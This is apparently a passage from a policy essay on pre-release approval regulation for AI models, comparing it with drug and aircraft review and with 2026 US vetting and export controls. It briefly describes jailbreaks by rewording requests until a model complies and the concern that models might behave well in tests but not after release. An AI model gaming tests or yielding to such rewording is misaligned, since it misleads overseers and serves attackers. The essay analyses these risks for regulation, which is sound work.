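The drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration, including years of laboratory work and human trials. Salvador looks only at the FDA's review, whose median length for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the number of approvals rose. But by the critics' figures, even 11 months would take up most of a model's commercial life, so AI review would have to be much faster than drug review.

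Salvador gives reasons to think that approval could be faster for AI models than for drugs or aircraft. Most experiments on a model take far less time than a clinical trial or a flight test. The firm and the regulator would plan the tests during training, and the firm would submit each result as soon as it was ready. After the first few approvals, regulators could also reuse standard tests. The first reviews wouldn't have that advantage, but Salvador expects the agency to have few projects then and more staff time for each. He still rates delay as a deep challenge, because cutting review time too far would make the approvals unreliable.

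He is less worried about small firms, which he thinks the government could subsidize, perhaps from user fees. The critics reply that many startups, unlike large companies, cannot survive a delayed release. A subsidy could pay for testing, but it would have to be much larger to replace months of lost sales.

Foreign competition limits how long a review could take. Salvador wrote in 2024 that no developer's lead lasted more than a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If a US review held back a model for that long, hackers might get similar abilities from an open model at about the time the reviewed model was released. The review would then have delayed access for people defending computer systems without doing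 much to stop attackers.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before, and that the acceleration began in April 2024. A month of delay therefore keeps users from larger improvements than it used to, but each new model is also a bigger step beyond what regulators have already examined.

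### How drug regulation became workable

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI are enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk. They do not think these obstacles are necessarily permanent, since the FDA's system took most of a century to develop. It began with a 1906 law that let the government act only against drugs already on sale, and pharmacology and statistics developed alongside the later rules.

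The agency also learned to decide sooner. In some areas of medicine, it now approves most or all new drugs based on surrogate endpoints, such as whether a tumor shrinks, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Experts still disagree about whether it should.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, could teach regulators what to look for before they have a veto. Other countries might undercut strict American rules for AI, although European drug regulators, who once asked for less evidence than the FDA, later moved toward its standards.

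Learning this way takes time, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks could leave the world in a state that is hard to escape. The FDA got its power over new drugs after a disaster that it could contain by recovering the remaining elixir. Its inspectors could not have recovered a model file that people had copied around the world.

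## Can a model be shown to be safe before release?

Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so a regulator has to learn most of what matters before release. Drug regulators can do this reasonably well because, as Carpenter and Ezell explain, they usually know what harms to look for.

### Why drug risks can be measured

A drug could in theory do harm in infinitely many ways, but specialists can list most of the likely ones. Many drugs put heavy demands on the liver, for example, so researchers have studied liver damage for decades. They can detect it and estimate how likely a drug is to cause it and how often it leads to a transplant or death. Cancer medicine has a subfield on the damage that cancer drugs do to the heart.

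Patients also resemble one another closely enough for researchers to pool their results. A simple illustration shows how much that helps. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of patients, and one patient's outcome has no bearing on another's. The chance that n patients all escape liver failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a trial with no cases, we set that chance to 5%:

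(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That still allows up to about 1,000 cases among a million users, which is one reason the FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval. This calculation works only for harms that patients would hardly ever suffer without the drug. Heart attacks are common, so researchers have to compare people who took the drug with people who didn't.

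### The same sum for a model

Now suppose a model will answer a billion queries a day. Its developer tests it on randomly chosen queries and finds no harmful answers.

| Test queries, all answered harmlessly | Highest plausible rate of harm | Harmful answers per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

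Three billion queries is only three days of normal use, so a large company might be able to run that many. But somebody would have to judge the answers. If an automated checker wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000, people would have to review 30,000 harmless answers. One harmful answer a day might also be far too many if it contained a working recipe for a biological weapon. To lower the limit to one a year, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion harmless answers in a row.

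The calculation also assumes that the test queries resemble those people send after release. Suppose an odd wording always gets a harmful answer, but only one ordinary query in 10 million uses it. A test of 3 million ordinary queries has about a 74% chance of missing it. If it does, the developer concludes that the model will give at most 1,000 harmful answers a day, which is correct for ordinary use. After release, someone posts the wording online, and soon one query in 100,000 uses it, which results in 10,000 harmful answers a day.

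Drug trials have a milder version of this problem. The patients who later take a drug may be older or sicker than those in the trial, but few of them deliberately try to make it harmful.

Developers try to find such wordings first by red teaming, in which testers attack the model as a malicious user would. Red teaming is useful, but it is a search rather than a random sample. If a team attacks a model for a month and finds nothing, there is no sample size n to put into the formula, and the result depends on how skilled the team was.

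### Harms without probabilities

Carpenter and Ezell's objection goes beyond sample size. They start with Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. For instance, we can describe a terrorist using a model to make a weapon without having any sound basis for saying that the chance is 1% or 0.001% a year. Carpenter and Ezell claim only that nobody knows whether AI risks can be given probabilities.

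Other harms may be missing from the list because nobody has imagined them. Carpenter and Ezell think AI is especially prone to this, since more capable models can create new routes to harm. Regulators may also assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen, which is known as the "Lucretius problem". Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but the tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Red teaming has the same weakness, because testers mostly try attacks they have already thought of.

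Still, a regulator can sometimes stop a harm without foreseeing it. Kelsey began sending back the thalidomide application because its evidence was poor, well before news of the birth defects arrived. A general demand for good evidence kept the drug off the American market long enough for the danger to show up elsewhere. That worked partly because other countries had approved the drug first. A regulator reviewing a model that nobody has yet released would have no warning from its use elsewhere.

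Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of refusing approval whenever someone can imagine a model ending the world. Someone can always imagine this, so a regulator who followed that rule would approve nothing. They want regulators to consider how people would respond to a disaster as well as how bad it could get.

### Putting numbers on risk

Three of the challenges that Salvador grades in *Certified Safe* are about demonstrating safety. Salvador grades putting numbers on risk as a blurry challenge, and both writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets each one as deep challenges.

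His example of precision comes from space launches, which the FAA also oversees. The expected number of casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast must not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or one casualty in 10,000 launches on average. Nobody could establish that by counting, because by the formula above it would take about 30,000 launches without a casualty. Engineers can instead calculate the figure from how often rockets fail, where the pieces would land and how many people live there. No comparable theory predicts what a frontier model will do, so AI developers can't make up for a lack of experience by calculating.

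Salvador mentions one attempt at a calculation, which Clymer and colleagues suggested: give each claim in a safety case a probability and combine them. Take the six-step argument that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. If each step has a 99% chance of being true, and the steps are independent, the chance that all six are true is

0.99^6 ≈ 0.94.

The remaining 6% is the chance that the argument is flawed and so gives no assurance, not the chance of an attack. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would require about 99.998% certainty in each step. It is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence that the specialists were as good as real attackers at thinking of methods.

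Salvador's main reply is that approval may not need exact numbers. A regulator could approve a model if the firm has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" and the remaining risk is not clearly unacceptable. The regulator can assess the first condition without probabilities, by asking whether another safeguard would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost. But the second condition still requires someone to judge how large the risk is, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can do this for catastrophic harms.

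Salvador also hopes that sandboxes (closed test environments) could produce enough data on a model's behavior to substitute for years of FDA or FAA experience. A sandbox would help with the shortage of data and might reveal behavior that nobody had predicted. But it would not make the tests resemble real use, because it contains only the systems and people that its builders thought to simulate.

I don't find the grade of "blurry" very reassuring. Salvador is right that many safety rules contain no probabilities, but those rules depend on a good list of what can go wrong.

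### Writing a complete list

Salvador calls this challenge "perhaps the most threatening." The Certification Basis is supposed to be sufficient by itself. The FAA can aim for that because it has a long record of what goes wrong in aircraft. For example, it requires an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated. That rule makes sense even without knowing exactly how likely this is to happen.

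Salvador worries little about the length of the list, since the FAA already manages thousands of conditions for large aircraft. He worries more that ruling out separate dangers one by one may never show that a model is safe. He accepts Carpenter and Ezell's points about unforeseen harms and the Lucretius problem, and adds that failures can combine. For example, a model might browse the internet safely and run code safely, but when it can do both, it might run malicious code it finds on a web page.

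Salvador suggests starting with broad principles and writing detailed rules as regulators gain experience. A principle such as "the model must not give significant help to someone attacking a power grid" covers methods of attack that nobody has listed, so a firm could not defend itself by saying that the rules didn't mention the method. But Salvador also wants requirements to be specific and testable, and a broad principle is neither. The firm would have to turn it into experiments, which would mean guessing the unlisted methods itself. Broad principles therefore address the legal problem of firms exploiting gaps in the rules, but not the scientific problem of testing for methods nobody has listed.

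Salvador would also invite public comment. When the US government restricted semiconductor exports in 2022, commenters found loopholes, and officials cited their comments heavily in the next year's revision. Commenters would probably find gaps in a Certification Basis too. They couldn't identify dangers that nobody had thought of, but someone outside a small agency may have thought of a large share of the dangers it would miss.

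### Showing that a model meets each requirement

Even a perfect list would be of little use without good tests. Salvador wants tests that nearly always pass a model that meets the requirement and fail one that doesn't, but it is hard to know whether a test is that accurate. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a test misses fewer than 5% of the models that break a requirement. By the same formula as before, the test would have to catch about 60 such models without missing any. There aren't 60 frontier models that everyone agrees break the requirement. Researchers could build flawed models on purpose, but those flaws may be easier to find than the ones that arise in ordinary training.

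Salvador replies that evaluations are improving, and that approval regulation would give firms a reason to improve them faster. In 2024 he pointed to work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the new AI safety institutes and the developers themselves. This is his most convincing reply, because it addresses the problem and Carpenter's models predict this incentive. But he conceded that the methods were still far from guaranteeing safety.

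A model can also score well but behave unreliably. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time, and its responses to different wordings are independent. The chance that it refuses ten wordings in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82%. A certification plan that required a 95% refusal rate would pass this model if it scored single answers but fail it if it scored sets of ten. The lower figure is usually the relevant one for a safety requirement, since an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies.

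Carpenter and Ezell also raise the concern that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests but not after release. They suggest supplementing behavioral tests with interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. Such research could in principle reveal a dangerous tendency even if no one finds the prompt that triggers it. When they wrote, researchers had applied it mostly to small models and only begun to try it on large ones.

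Tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer even once, it clearly has the skill to do so. If it fails, the testers may simply have asked in the wrong way. A regulator can therefore measure dangerous capabilities with some confidence long before it can certify that a model is safe. In June 2026, the US government set out to measure those capabilities.

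### The vetting of 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

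The order does not make government approval a condition of release, and it expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also does not define a safe model, since the benchmark only determines which models the government would like to examine. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction" but objected to the NSA director's discretion, which he feared the government could use against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic, as O'Brien reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

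Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone to ensure compliance. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards against misuse (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

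The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

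The Cato Institute later complained that nobody knew what had made these models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. It concluded that the executive order might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, and a worse one than a formal agency, which would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals.

Cato blames the voluntary framework for a shutdown that the government imposed through export controls before the framework existed. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported the framework's completion only on August 3. Cato's complaint is fairer as a criticism of the export-control decision. The government had not published its directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* examined the legal questions. Cato also says the government justified the controls with verbal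 evidence and no report of an expert evaluation, although Anthropic says officials had earlier assured it that the model was safe.

### Would a Certification Basis have helped?

Salvador's proposal would have answered part of Cato's complaint. Its requirements depend on how a firm plans to release a model. Fable and Mythos have the same underlying capabilities, but Mythos goes to selected organizations, while Fable has more safeguards and is for general use. The requirements for Mythos could have focused on who would get access, and those for Fable on how well its safeguards resisted jailbreaks. Anthropic would have known before release what it had to show, and a regulator that later suspended a model could have named the requirement the model no longer met.

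But someone would have had to decide how much resistance to jailbreaks was enough, and there was no agreed scale. Bove reports that Anthropic announced only after the standoff that it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for jailbreak severity and a shared response plan. Without a common score, the FAIA might have required Fable's safeguards to be "adequate", and the company and the government would have had much the same argument, but at least before customers came to depend on the model.

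A Certification Basis would not necessarily have been public either. Regulators have a good reason to keep some test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to pass them, but this is a weaker reason for hiding the standard itself. The 2026 framework keeps both secret. Its benchmarking process and threshold for coverage are classified, and the administration does not plan to publish the rest, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Congress could require the FAIA to publish each model's requirements and the agency's reasons for approving or refusing it, while keeping the test questions secret.

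Congress would also have to decide what approval protects a firm from. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Unless a new law limited that power, the Commerce Department could also impose controls on a model that had met every requirement on the FAIA's list.
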